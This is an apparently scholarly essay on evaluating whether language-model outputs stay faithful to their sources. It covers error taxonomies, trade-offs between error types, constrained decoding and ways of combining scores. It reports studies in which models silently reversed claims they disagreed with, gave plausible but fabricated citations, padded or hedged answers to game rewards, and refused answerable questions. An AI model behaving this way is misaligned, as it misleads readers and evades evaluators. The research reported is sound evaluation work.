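In tasks that restate a source, a model can write a true statement without using the source. If the source dates the Battle of White Mountain to 1620 and the model writes "1620", the date may have come from the source or from the model's training data. To find out which, an evaluator can change the date in the source to 2013. If the model still writes "1620" instead of "2013", it is relying on its training data. An evaluator can also use a source about invented people and places. The training data contains no facts about them, so every detail in the output must be either taken from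 the source or made up.

GEM used altered and invented data for this purpose, and Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They turned questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into 2,847 sets of triples. Some sets were factual, some were altered by swapping in real names and values from elsewhere, and some used fictional ones. Nine open models wrote up every set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The models' instructions were to use only the triples and not to infer, embellish or generalise. They also had to classify each set as factual, altered or fictional.

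An LLM judge, Kimi K3, scored the texts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, lowering the score for omissions and use of the wrong language as well as for unfaithful content. On matched sets, the average was 4.49 for factual data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for altered data, so altered data scored only about 0.05 points below factual data. Telling the models to treat even implausible triples as authoritative made almost no difference.

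Even this small penalty may come from the judge. Kimi's scores were higher than the human annotators' by 0.35 points on factual data but only 0.16 on altered data. That difference in leniency is about four times the penalty. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the penalty was 0.177, but its scores matched human scores much less closely. On 108 texts not used to tune the judging prompt, its weighted kappa was 0.350, against 0.711 for Kimi.

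The researchers also sorted the errors into six categories. Each cell below gives the percentages of texts with that error in the sets that the writing model itself had classed as factual, fictional and altered, in that order.

| Error | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, or triples left unconverted | 0.7 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 20.6 / 23.7 / 34.6 |
| Unsupported information | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 12.8 / 7.2 |
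| Relation reversed | 0.4 / 0.7 / 0.8 | 2.9 / 2.6 / 2.9 |
| Source fact missing | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 9.7 / 7.1 / 8.1 |
| Wrong relation | 0.7 / 1.3 / 0.7 | 5.2 / 4.1 / 6.1 |
| Wrong name or value | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 2.1 / 4.7 / 3.4 |

The 12.8% figure may reflect the behavior of one small model, Tiny Aya, more than a general tendency of small models to invent more when they think the data is fictional. Tiny Aya called 78% of the sets fictional and accounts for about four fifths of the texts behind the figure. The small models were also barely better than chance at classifying the data.

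In a few outputs, the model's memorized knowledge overrode the source. Llama 4 Scout wrote "1620" for the battle when the source gave 2013. Tiny Aya received a triple giving Austria's short name as "PIENAP" and wrote instead that Austria is officially the Republic of Austria, in the heart of Europe. That sentence is true but fails the task completely. An evaluator who counted only false statements would have missed both errors.

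### Incorrect, not checkable and misleading

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, use labels that separate contradictions from unsupported additions without asking whether the additions are true. Their judging prompt illustrates the labels with a short text about Aditi Bhagwat, whom the data describes only as a television actor born on 18 January 1981:

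- Giving the birth year as 1991 is *Incorrect*, because it contradicts the data.
- "Popular" and "Indian" are *Not Checkable*, because the data covers neither.
- "Used to be" an actor is *Misleading*, because it suggests that Bhagwat is no longer alive.
- A closing remark that the data comes from a knowledge graph is superfluous and counts as *Other*, along with faults of grammar and style.

"Award-winning" would be Not Checkable under this scheme, whether or not Lind had won anything. Omissions don't count as errors.

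Song and colleagues tested models on describing Wikidata entries and phones, summarising ice hockey games, forecasting weather from data and captioning charts. The table shows the average number of errors GPT-5.1 found per text. The distilled model learned from texts a larger model wrote for similar data.

| Model | Incorrect | Not Checkable | Misleading | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
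| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

(GPT-4.1's figures add up to 0.68 errors per text, while the paper's separate results for the five domains average 0.57, so one set must be slightly off.)

GPT-4.1 rarely contradicted the data, and about two thirds of its errors were additions. It made the most errors on phones, a subject about which a large model has probably learned many correct details. Some of its additions may well have been true, but the labels don't show which. Most of the distilled model's errors were contradictions. Someone who minds only false statements might therefore prefer GPT-4.1 by a wider margin than someone who counts every error.

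Three of the researchers annotated 240 texts. Their agreement on the number of errors per text, measured by alpha, was 0.549 for Incorrect, 0.530 for Not Checkable and only 0.033 for Misleading. Readers evidently differ a great deal on whether a true phrase gives the wrong impression.

LLM judges also applied the error categories differently. On the same 48 weather reports, GPT-5.1 marked 20 spans as Not Checkable and 7 as Misleading, while Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 1 as Not Checkable and 57 as Misleading. The two judges agreed well on which systems made more errors overall, so an evaluator can use them to rank systems, but shouldn't rely on either to count the weather reports that contain unsupported claims.

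### Inference, background, generalisation and advice

Inferences are difficult because a statement can follow from the source without appearing in it. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives, although the article never states the number. If a reader can work out the number from the article, the source supports it. "Born in Norway" is almost as safe for Lind, but it relies on knowing that Oslo is in Norway. "Norwegian" is not safe, since a person born in Oslo may have another nationality.

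Guidelines differ on when added content counts as an error. Huidrom and colleagues let annotators accept "plays for" when the source names a footballer's youth club. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, the DeepSeek judge marked "is a neurologist" as an error when the source gave the person's field as neurology. This stricter reading is defensible because someone can work in neurology without being a neurologist, but many annotators would accept the phrase.

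Added background can be the most useful part of a summary. A foreign reader may need to know that Oslo is Norway's capital, and *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* points out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. But readers can't tell which parts came from the document. This hardly matters in a news summary for the general public, whereas in a summary of a witness statement, a true detail that the witness never mentioned misrepresents the evidence.

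A generalisation is easy to miss because it may add no new name, date or number. It is an error when it makes a broader claim than the source supports. For example, "Lind designs libraries" doesn't follow from "Lind designed a library". A claim about all river basins doesn't follow from a finding about one basin either, and Chen, Chen and colleagues used this change as one of their edits to test LLM judges. A claim that is only less specific than the source does follow from it. The guidelines from Song and colleagues accept such wording, including rounded values, so "about 8°C" is fine for 7.77°C.

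Unrequested advice often can't be checked against the source. If a reply about Lind ends with "Contact the studio early, as good architects are busy", the recommendation itself is neither true nor false. Whether it counts as an error depends on whether the user wanted it. A warning to seek help after an overdose is probably welcome in an answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller, but it is an error in a translation of a leaflet that doesn't contain it.

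### A rule for annotators

An annotator can deal with most of these cases by asking four questions in a fixed order.

1. **Does the source support the statement?** If it does, directly or by an inference that needs no outside fact, the statement is not added content. If the source contradicts it, it is an error even if true, unless the prompt asked for corrections.
2. **Did the prompt allow outside material?** If not, an unsupported statement is an error. The annotator can still note whether it is true.
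3. **Is it true?** A false statement is an error wherever the prompt called for facts. This question doesn't apply to fiction or to pure advice.
4. **Was it wanted?** A permitted addition that the user has no use for is a fault of relevance, and the annotator should count it separately from unsupported and false statements.

The table applies the rule to some of the examples above.

| Addition | Deciding question | Verdict |
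|---|---|---|
| "Award-winning", when the prompt says "using only" | 2 | Error, even if Lind won awards |
| "1620", when the source says 2013 | 1 | Error |
| "In 1937", in the answer about Guernica | 3 | Not an error |
| Lind's library, in a story | 4 | Not an error |
| "2016", in a news summary | 2 | Depends on the guidelines |
| Advice to contact Lind's studio early, in an open-ended reply | 4 | Probably unwanted |

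The second question, whether the task allows outside material, is the hardest to answer from the prompt alone, because people who ask for a summary rarely say whether they want background. The evaluator therefore has to choose a default for each task before annotation starts. It is sensible to forbid outside material in data-to-text and translation tasks and to allow it in answers to general questions. For summaries, the choice should depend on whether readers will treat them as a record of the document.

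The other questions also require judgement. Annotators will differ over how obvious an inference has to be, and some claims are too obscure to check in the time available, so they need an "unverified" label. The question of what the user wanted will probably produce the most disagreement, as it did in FaithBench. Putting it last limits that disagreement, because annotators only ask it about statements that have passed the other tests. If they record each answer as well as the final verdict, an evaluator who counts only false statements can recalculate the error rate from the same annotations. This requires someone to have also checked the truth of statements that failed an earlier test.

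## Whether reducing one kind of error increases another

A change that makes a model invent less content may also make it leave out more facts or break more constraints. To tell whether the model has improved overall, a developer has to score the other criteria too and compare the model fairly before and after the change.

Comparing two systems, such as GEM's paraphrasing and rule-based systems, is a poor way to find a trade-off because the systems usually differ in more than one respect. The comparison can also hide a trade-off that exists within each system, since better systems tend to make fewer errors of every kind.

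Translation has a clear example of this. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, used annotators' error marks to score machine translations out of 25 for accuracy and for fluency. Across the whole collection, the two scores had a positive correlation of 0.39. Among translations of the same sentence, most of the correlations were negative. One German version of "I issued you a refund of the book" used the ordinary word for "gave" and scored 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. A version with the exact verb in a stiff, formal tense scored 25 and 23. (Simpson's paradox is the name for a relationship that disappears or reverses when the data are split into groups.)

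Part of that negative correlation may be arithmetic. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation $y$, Lim and colleagues start from

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

where $p(x \mid y)$ stands for accuracy and $p(y)$ for fluency. If the candidates are all about equally good overall, the product is roughly constant, so the more accurate ones have to be less fluent. That would be true even if nobody ever had to give up fluency to make a translation more accurate.

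A better experiment takes one model and one set of prompts, changes one thing, and scores every criterion before and after. If inventions fall and omissions rise, the change caused both. This shows only that one way of reducing inventions increases omissions. Another way might not, so a trade-off looks unavoidable only if several methods produce it.

### Reasoning under a strict constraint

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, ran an experiment of this kind on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. The prompt asked for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on a topic in computer science, a field where much of the best-known work appears at conferences rather than in journals. The models had no search tools. They had to fill in every field of each record and add no explanation, so they couldn't say that they knew of fewer than ten suitable articles.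 Each model answered for 25 topics, once with reasoning turned up and once with it off (or at its minimum, for Gemini). Students looked up all the records.

| Record | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conference paper or preprint, given as such | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real conference paper or preprint, given as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
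| Paper that doesn't exist | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these faults | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, and may include records with small mistakes such as a wrong page number. The paper also prints 8.8% for GPT-5.2's non-existent papers without reasoning, but its own count is 20 out of 250.)

The first row contains failures of adherence, and the next two contain false content. In one case, a reasoning model listed Autoformer, a well-known NeurIPS paper, as an IEEE journal article and made up an issue number to match. Niimi concludes that reasoning models produce fewer open violations but more distortions that are harder to detect.

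Most of the gain in adherence from reasoning was real. Reasoning cut GPT-5.2's open violations by 61.6 percentage points and raised its share of records with none of the three faults by 52.8 points. For Gemini, open violations fell by 40 points and the share of records without these faults rose by 28. But false records also rose, from 12.8% to 21.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 12.8% to 24.8% for Gemini. When GPT-5.2 chose a conference paper or preprint, it labelled it a journal article 45% of the time with reasoning, compared with 6% without.

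The increase in misattributed papers was statistically significant for both models, while the increase in non-existent papers was significant only for Gemini. Niimi suggests letting models say "I don't know" when they can't meet a constraint. This seems sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment measured the effect of reasoning, but it had no version without the journal constraint, so it can't show how many inventions the constraint caused.

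### One reward for each kind of error

Training offers a more direct test, because developers can choose how heavily to penalise each error. The standard method, as in InstructGPT, rewards a model with one number for the whole reply. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used three reward models instead. They trained T5-large, a small model by today's standards, to answer questions from supplied passages. Their first reward model checks each clause for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The second checks each sentence for facts that are wrong or that the passages don't support, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. Leaving out some detail, the total is

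$$w_1 \sum_{\text{clauses}} R_1 + w_2 \sum_{\text{sentences}} R_2 + w_3 R_3 - \text{penalty}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are +1 for a stretch without the error and −1 for one with it. The penalty keeps the model close to its original way of writing, so that it stays fluent. The researchers fixed $w_2$ at 0.5 and $w_3$ at 0.3 and changed only $w_1$, the weight on relevance.

| Weight on relevance | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged correct | Completeness score | Average length |
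|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

Suppose a sentence has two clauses and is off the point but supported by the passages. Apart from completeness and the penalty, it gains 0.5 for being correct and loses the relevance weight, $w_1$, for each clause. The total is −0.3 with the highest weight, −0.1 with the middle one and +0.1 with the lowest. Padding an answer with such sentences therefore raises the score only at the lowest weight, which helps to explain the pattern.

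Here, the longer answers contained a smaller share of errors. The model lengthened its answers by taking more from the passages, which made them more complete and better supported but less relevant. So reducing omissions doesn't have to increase unsupported content when there is plenty of source text to copy.

The team also removed one reward at a time. Without the relevance reward, the average answer length grew from 102 to 179 as the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward, the model tended to answer directly and ignore the passages, and the share of sentences judged correct fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. Without the completeness reward, the answers were concise and factual but incomplete.

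These scores come from the same reward models that trained the system, whose outputs differed from human labels in roughly 22–30% of cases. Wu, Hu and colleagues also read 30 examples themselves, and 24 fitted the pattern in the table. They then had people compare the middle setting with a model trained on ordinary preferences. Preference training had greatly reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Training with three rewards did better than preference training on every kind of error. This is a good argument for separate scores, although the weights still have to be chosen.

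### Following instructions and keeping to the source

Training data can create a similar conflict without any explicit weights. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further trained Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, on summarisation and on answering questions from passages. They used an automatic check to score whether the source supported the model's answers, and measured instruction following by having GPT-4 rate the model's replies to open-ended prompts.

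| Model | Support: summaries and full-sentence answers | Support: short extracted answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Trained on source-based tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Trained on both kinds of data, mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then trained on its own best answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The 0.10 looks worse than it is because a short answer counted as supported only if it was copied word for word from the source. A correct answer in the model's own words scored zero.

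The conflict also appeared in the other direction. When the team trained a model on source-based tasks and then on general instructions, instruction following rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but support for summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The second stage also made answers longer, which gives a model more chances to make errors, but support fell substantially for short answers too.

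The bottom half of the table suggests that most of this loss is forgetting, and that better training could mostly avoid the trade-off in the second row. Mixing the two kinds of data nearly removed the loss. For the last row, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, automatic judges picked the best, and the team trained the model on 2,000 of those. The resulting model beat source-only training on support and almost matched the original Vicuna on instruction following.

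"Instruction following" is also a slightly misleading name for what GPT-4 rated. The prompts for the source-based tasks prohibited new information, so an unsupported answer broke an instruction too. The experiment compares general helpfulness on one set of prompts with how well the source supports the answers on another.

More recent work has found a conflict that is harder to explain by forgetting. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim. A model would agree with the claim in one version and disagree with it in the other, for example because it is medical misinformation. The task is only to summarise the document, so a good summary reports the claim whether or not the model agrees with it. The researchers measured how much less often models reported the claim when they disagreed with it.

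They also tested Tulu-3 70B, an open model, at successive stages of training. The gap was 4.2 percentage points after training on example responses and 31.2 points after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On safety-related topics, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that stated the opposite of the document without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

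Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data marks faithful summaries of harmful claims as bad responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO still added 11.5 points to the gap in a separate training run without safety data. Even so, comparing stages of one model gives much better evidence than comparing different models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports a smaller finding that agrees. It compares models before and after instruction tuning, and finds that the tuned versions are generally no more likely, and often less likely, to follow a context that contradicts what they have learned.

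### Forcing a valid format

Validity is the only criterion that a developer can guarantee. In *constrained decoding*, a program blocks every next word or symbol that would break a grammar or a *schema* (a list of a record's required fields and the type of value each one takes), and the model chooses from the rest. A record for Mara Lind would always have an occupation and a birthplace in the right places. Researchers have argued for two years about whether constrained decoding makes the contents worse.

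Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the argument in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, where they found that models did worse at maths and letter puzzles when they had to answer in a data format such as JSON. On classification tasks, a strict format often helped, probably because it narrowed the choice of answers. At least one of the bad results, on a letter puzzle, occurred because GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time, so the model answered without working anything out first.

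*Say What You Mean*, which Kurt wrote on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured generation, disputed the evaluations. A test in the original paper also gave milder results when GPT-4o mini used a proper schema. The model scored 91.7% on maths with the schema and 94.6% in free text, but did slightly better with the schema on the letter puzzle, scoring 86.1% against 83.1%.

The early comparisons did not separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two separately. Across six open models, average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a program also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Enforcement lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

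Three newer commercial models' scores did not fall on average when the format was only requested in the prompt. When the format was enforced, one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, dropped 59 points on maths in XML (another data format) because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. This did not happen with JSON. For the open models, writing the answer freely and reformatting it in a second step recovered most of the loss.

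Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. If $P$ is the probability that the model writes the correct answer $Y^*$, blocking invalid words changes it to

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is the probability the model gave to the permitted words at step $t$ on the way to that answer. No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so the result can't be smaller than $P$. If the model gave 20% of its probability to invalid words at one step and none elsewhere, a 40% chance of the correct answer would become 50%. Their experiments on ten open models mostly agree. With the same prompt and the same expected format, enforcement combined with limits on the answer (exactly four letters, say) consistently did as well as free generation or better.

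The proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that the model's reasoning beforehand stays the same. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. So it shows that enforcement doesn't reduce the number of answers that are both correct and valid. It doesn't show that enforcement has no effect on the content.

In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), enforcing a schema on three very small models raised validity from 61.5% to 100%. Correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0% when format was ignored, but only from 12.0% to 11.0% when answers also had to be usable. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and software that rejects malformed records will still accept these.

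Ray also reports a much larger loss on calendar bookings, where enforcement cut correct bookings from 91.5% to 48.0% even though every output was valid with or without it. In all but two of the 104 failures, the only mistake was the meeting length (180 minutes instead of 30, in one case). Since the outputs already fitted the schema without enforcement, blocking invalid words should have changed very little. Ray attributes the loss to small models having little capacity to spare for formatting, but an error this narrow looks more like a quirk in how the software enforced the schema, perhaps in its spacing or field order.

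Enforcement itself may still do harm. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) argues that blocking words distorts the output most when the model had given little probability to the permitted ones. When one small model wrote a free draft first, the share of its maths answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. But the draft also lets the model work out the answer, so the gain doesn't show that blocking words was the problem.

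For a developer choosing a setup now, an enforced schema is more likely to make bad content look fine than to ruin good content. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested four models on turning customers' requests into orders, with and without an enforced schema. Enforcing the schema changed the share of orders with the right content by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points. Qwen3-30B got about 31% of orders right with or without it.

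A badly designed schema can also directly cause inventions. If a record for Lind has a compulsory awards field and the source mentions no awards, the model can't omit the field without making the record invalid. The schema needs to accept an empty value, for the same reason that Niimi's prompt needed to accept fewer than ten articles.

### Short answers, vague answers and refusals

A model can easily avoid inventing facts by stating fewer of them, but it may then leave out facts from the source. Suppose the source gives Mara Lind's occupation and birthplace, and the output is "Mara Lind has a job and was born somewhere." The source supports both claims, so precision is 2/2, but the output conveys neither the occupation nor the birthplace, so recall is 0/2. A refusal makes no claims, so its precision is undefined (0/0), and a program that only counts unsupported claims will give it a perfect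 score.

Training can push models towards such answers. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023) describes a model that had to explain its answers to questions. When the researchers rewarded only factual correctness, the model began to repeat itself, since repeating a true statement doesn't risk a false one. When they also rewarded varied vocabulary, it began to leave its explanations unfinished.

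A model can also avoid factual errors by saying more, so length alone won't reveal the problem. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for factual precision raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, and the answers also contained more supported facts. Yet they won only 43.5% of quality comparisons. Adding a reward for detail further improved both factual measures, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The model was adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance reduced this padding. Checking for omissions would catch the vague sentence about Lind, but detecting padding requires a relevance score.

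Refusals are harder to score because they are sometimes right. If someone asks where Lind studied and the source doesn't include that information, the best answer is to say so. Every refusal counts as a failure on a test with only answerable questions, but a model can do well on a test with only unanswerable ones by always refusing. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one context that contains enough information to answer it and one that doesn't, so a model that always refuses fails half the test.

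The paper uses the same pairs for training. It rewards the model for declining to answer when the context has too little information. When the context has enough, a correct answer gets the highest reward, and even a wrong answer gets more than a refusal. This should discourage needless refusals, but it could also encourage guessing when a model can't tell whether the context is sufficient.

Refusals are also easier for the reader to notice than inventions. On safety-related topics in the study by Zahraei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents it disagreed with and reversed the claim in 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B after DPO reversed the claim in 46.9%. An evaluator who counted missing and wrong summaries together would see little difference between the two models. But readers know to read the document after a refusal and have no reason to after a reversed summary.

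## How to combine the scores when an output fails in several ways

An evaluator who has scored outputs on validity, adherence and added content usually has to choose a system or decide whether a new version is good enough to release. There are three common ways to use the separate scores in that decision. A *gate* is a check that an output must pass before its other scores count. A *weighted sum* gives each error a penalty and adds up the penalties. A *profile* reports each score without a total, so readers have to weigh the errors themselves. The choice of method can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on which errors each output contains.

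### Gates

A gate is an obvious remedy for vague answers, which avoid unsupported claims by conveying almost nothing. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark has had one from the start. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request about it and an instruction to use only that document. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell and gets the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this sentence, but the answer gives no reasons.

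Three LLM judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) check whether an answer addresses the request well enough and whether the document supports every claim in it. An answer counts as inaccurate if it fails the first check or contains even one unsupported claim. The final score is the percentage of accurate answers, averaged over the judges.

Jacovi and colleagues report that disqualification lowered scores by 1–5%. In their tables, the models' average scores fell by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. The top two models also swapped places. Gemini 1.5 Flash led Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental by 85.8% to 85.6% before disqualification, but trailed it by 82.9% to 83.6% afterwards. Each score has a margin of error of nearly two points, so neither order is reliable.

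The judges were also poor at deciding which answers to disqualify. On 450 labelled answers, their macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for eligible and ineligible answers) was between 55 and 61. The paper doesn't specify which class its error rates refer to, but the small drop in scores only makes sense if the judges accepted most ineligible answers. On that reading, a third of the test answers were ineligible, and the judges missed 63%, 74% and 81% of them. The judges classified 67–70% of all answers correctly, while accepting every answer would have been correct for 67%.

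An answer is disqualified only if all three judges reject it. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst answers. Since the most lenient judge caught only 19% of the ineligible answers in the test, the three together can't have caught more than that. The benchmark therefore mainly measures support and only lightly penalizes ignoring the request. One of its prompts asks for exactly three bullet points in each explanation, and an answer with four would probably still be accepted as eligible.

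Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts and the gate but switched to two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They tested how well these judges check support (macro-F1 was about 65) but report no such test for the gate. They give only the scores after disqualification. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%) and GPT-5 (69.6%). These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the judges are different. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, describes a later setup with three judges, in which an answer still passes the gate if any one of them approves it.

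Anyone using an LLM judge to pass or reject outputs needs to know how often it passes bad ones and how often it rejects good ones. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. With a pass mark of four to seven points, 4–10% of its pass/fail decisions were wrong. Zhu recommends publishing both error rates, since a judge like this one passes too many bad answers.

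When a program can check validity, validity is a safer basis for a gate than adherence. A data file either parses or it doesn't, whereas judges can disagree about whether an answer addresses a request.

### Weighted sums

A gate gives a small failure the same score as a complete one, while a weighted sum can count an error without rejecting the whole output. The best-known weights come from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors under MQM, the error-marking scheme described earlier, and gave each error a weight.

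| Error | Cost |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to annotate | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral (a matter of opinion) | 0 |

A garbled segment gets the same penalty as five major errors, which is the maximum because annotators mark at most five errors per segment. This is a sensible way to handle text that is too broken to check for added content. Otherwise, a segment could score well because nobody could work out what was wrong with it.

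To choose a weight for major errors, Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of systems was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. That makes it a good choice for ranking translation systems, but it isn't evidence that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one. The low weight for minor punctuation errors is related to harm, since these errors don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them.

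These weights greatly affect how much each kind of error contributes to the total. In the English–German data, punctuation accounted for 20% of the errors marked but less than 2% of the machine translations' total penalty. Accuracy errors accounted for 42% of the errors marked and 62% of the penalty.

Adding up penalty points also hides how severe the individual errors were, because five minor errors give the same total as one major error. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) uses a cutoff of 5 points to separate segments with a major error from those with only a few minor ones, so a segment with five minor errors is grouped with those that have a major error.

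Other schemes use quite different weights:

- *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) rates each error from 1 to 4 and adds up the ratings, so the worst error counts four times as much as the mildest.
- *LQM* (2026) uses 1, 5 and 25, then divides the total by the number of words. In a text of 25 words or fewer, one critical error reduces the score to zero, just as failing a gate would.
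- *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) follows a Japanese scheme with weights of 1, 10 and 100.

### Profiles

Reporting the scores separately, as a profile, avoids having to choose weights. Cheng and colleagues run four tests of factual accuracy, including FACTS Grounding, and say analysing them separately gives the most complete insight. They still rank models by the average of the four, because one number makes comparison easier. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average but came fourth on FACTS Grounding, so a company that wants a model to answer questions about its documents might choose a different one.

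Sometimes a profile of separate scores is enough to settle a comparison. In the English–German study by Freitag and colleagues, all three human translations had lower penalties than any machine translation for both major and minor errors, so no choice of weights for the two could have ranked a machine translation first. More often, each system does better on some kinds of error and worse on others. Anyone choosing between them then has to decide how much each kind matters, even if they never write the weights down.

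Leaving readers to combine the scores makes sense for a public benchmark, because its readers have different needs. It doesn't work for an automatic process that has to accept or reject each new version of a model, or for training, which usually needs a single number.

### Two systems in opposite orders

Suppose two systems each write 100 short records about people like Mara Lind. Every record meets the prompt's constraints, so the only possible faults are an invalid format and added content. For now, annotators check for added content only in records with a valid format.

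| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 40 | 5 |
| Valid, with added content | 6 | 19 |
| Valid, nothing added | 54 | 76 |
| Share of valid records with added content | 10% | 20% |
| Total cost if each fault costs 1 | 46 | 24 |
| Total cost if added content costs 5 | 70 | 100 |

If we check validity first and then check only the valid records for added content, A scores 54 and B scores 76. An equally weighted sum also ranks B higher, because each faulty record loses one point. But the share of valid records with added content is twice as large for B, and A ranks higher if each of those records loses 5 points instead of one.

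If added content costs $w$ times as much as an invalid record, the totals are equal when

$$40 + 6w = 5 + 19w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{35}{13} \approx 2.7$$

B is better below that weight, and A is better above it. A developer could truthfully advertise A as having half the hallucination rate, or B as producing 22 more correct records per hundred.

### Percentages of what?

The 10% and 20% in the example are shares of the valid records, of which A has 60 and B has 95. Out of all 100 records, the shares are 6% and 19%. Neither pair includes added content in invalid records, because nobody checked those records for it.

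A's 40 invalid records may also contain added content. A's true rate of added content is 6% if none of them do and 46% if all of them do, while B's is between 19% and 24%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the counts which system adds content more often. A would match B's lowest possible rate if 13 of its invalid records contained additions, which is quite plausible because a difficult prompt may cause both kinds of error.

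Annotators can often narrow the range by checking the invalid records too. A person can still spot an invented award in a record that a program can't read because of a missing bracket. Comparing the systems only on prompts where both produced valid records also helps. Otherwise, A's rate may be low just because its records for the hard prompts were invalid and weren't counted.

The right denominator depends on how the system will be used. Suppose a program rejects invalid records and asks the system to try again, with the same chances each time. A then needs about 167 attempts to produce 100 valid records, 10 of which contain additions. B needs about 105, but 20 of its valid records contain additions. The 10% and 20% are the relevant rates for this user, who may well prefer A. A user who gets only one attempt per record has more reason to look at the 54 and 76.

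Real rankings can change in the same way. On a test of factual questions, Cheng and colleagues found that o3 answered 57.0% correctly and GPT-5 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, while o3 declined only 1.9%. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. So o3 gave slightly more correct answers overall, but an answer from GPT-5 was more likely to be correct.

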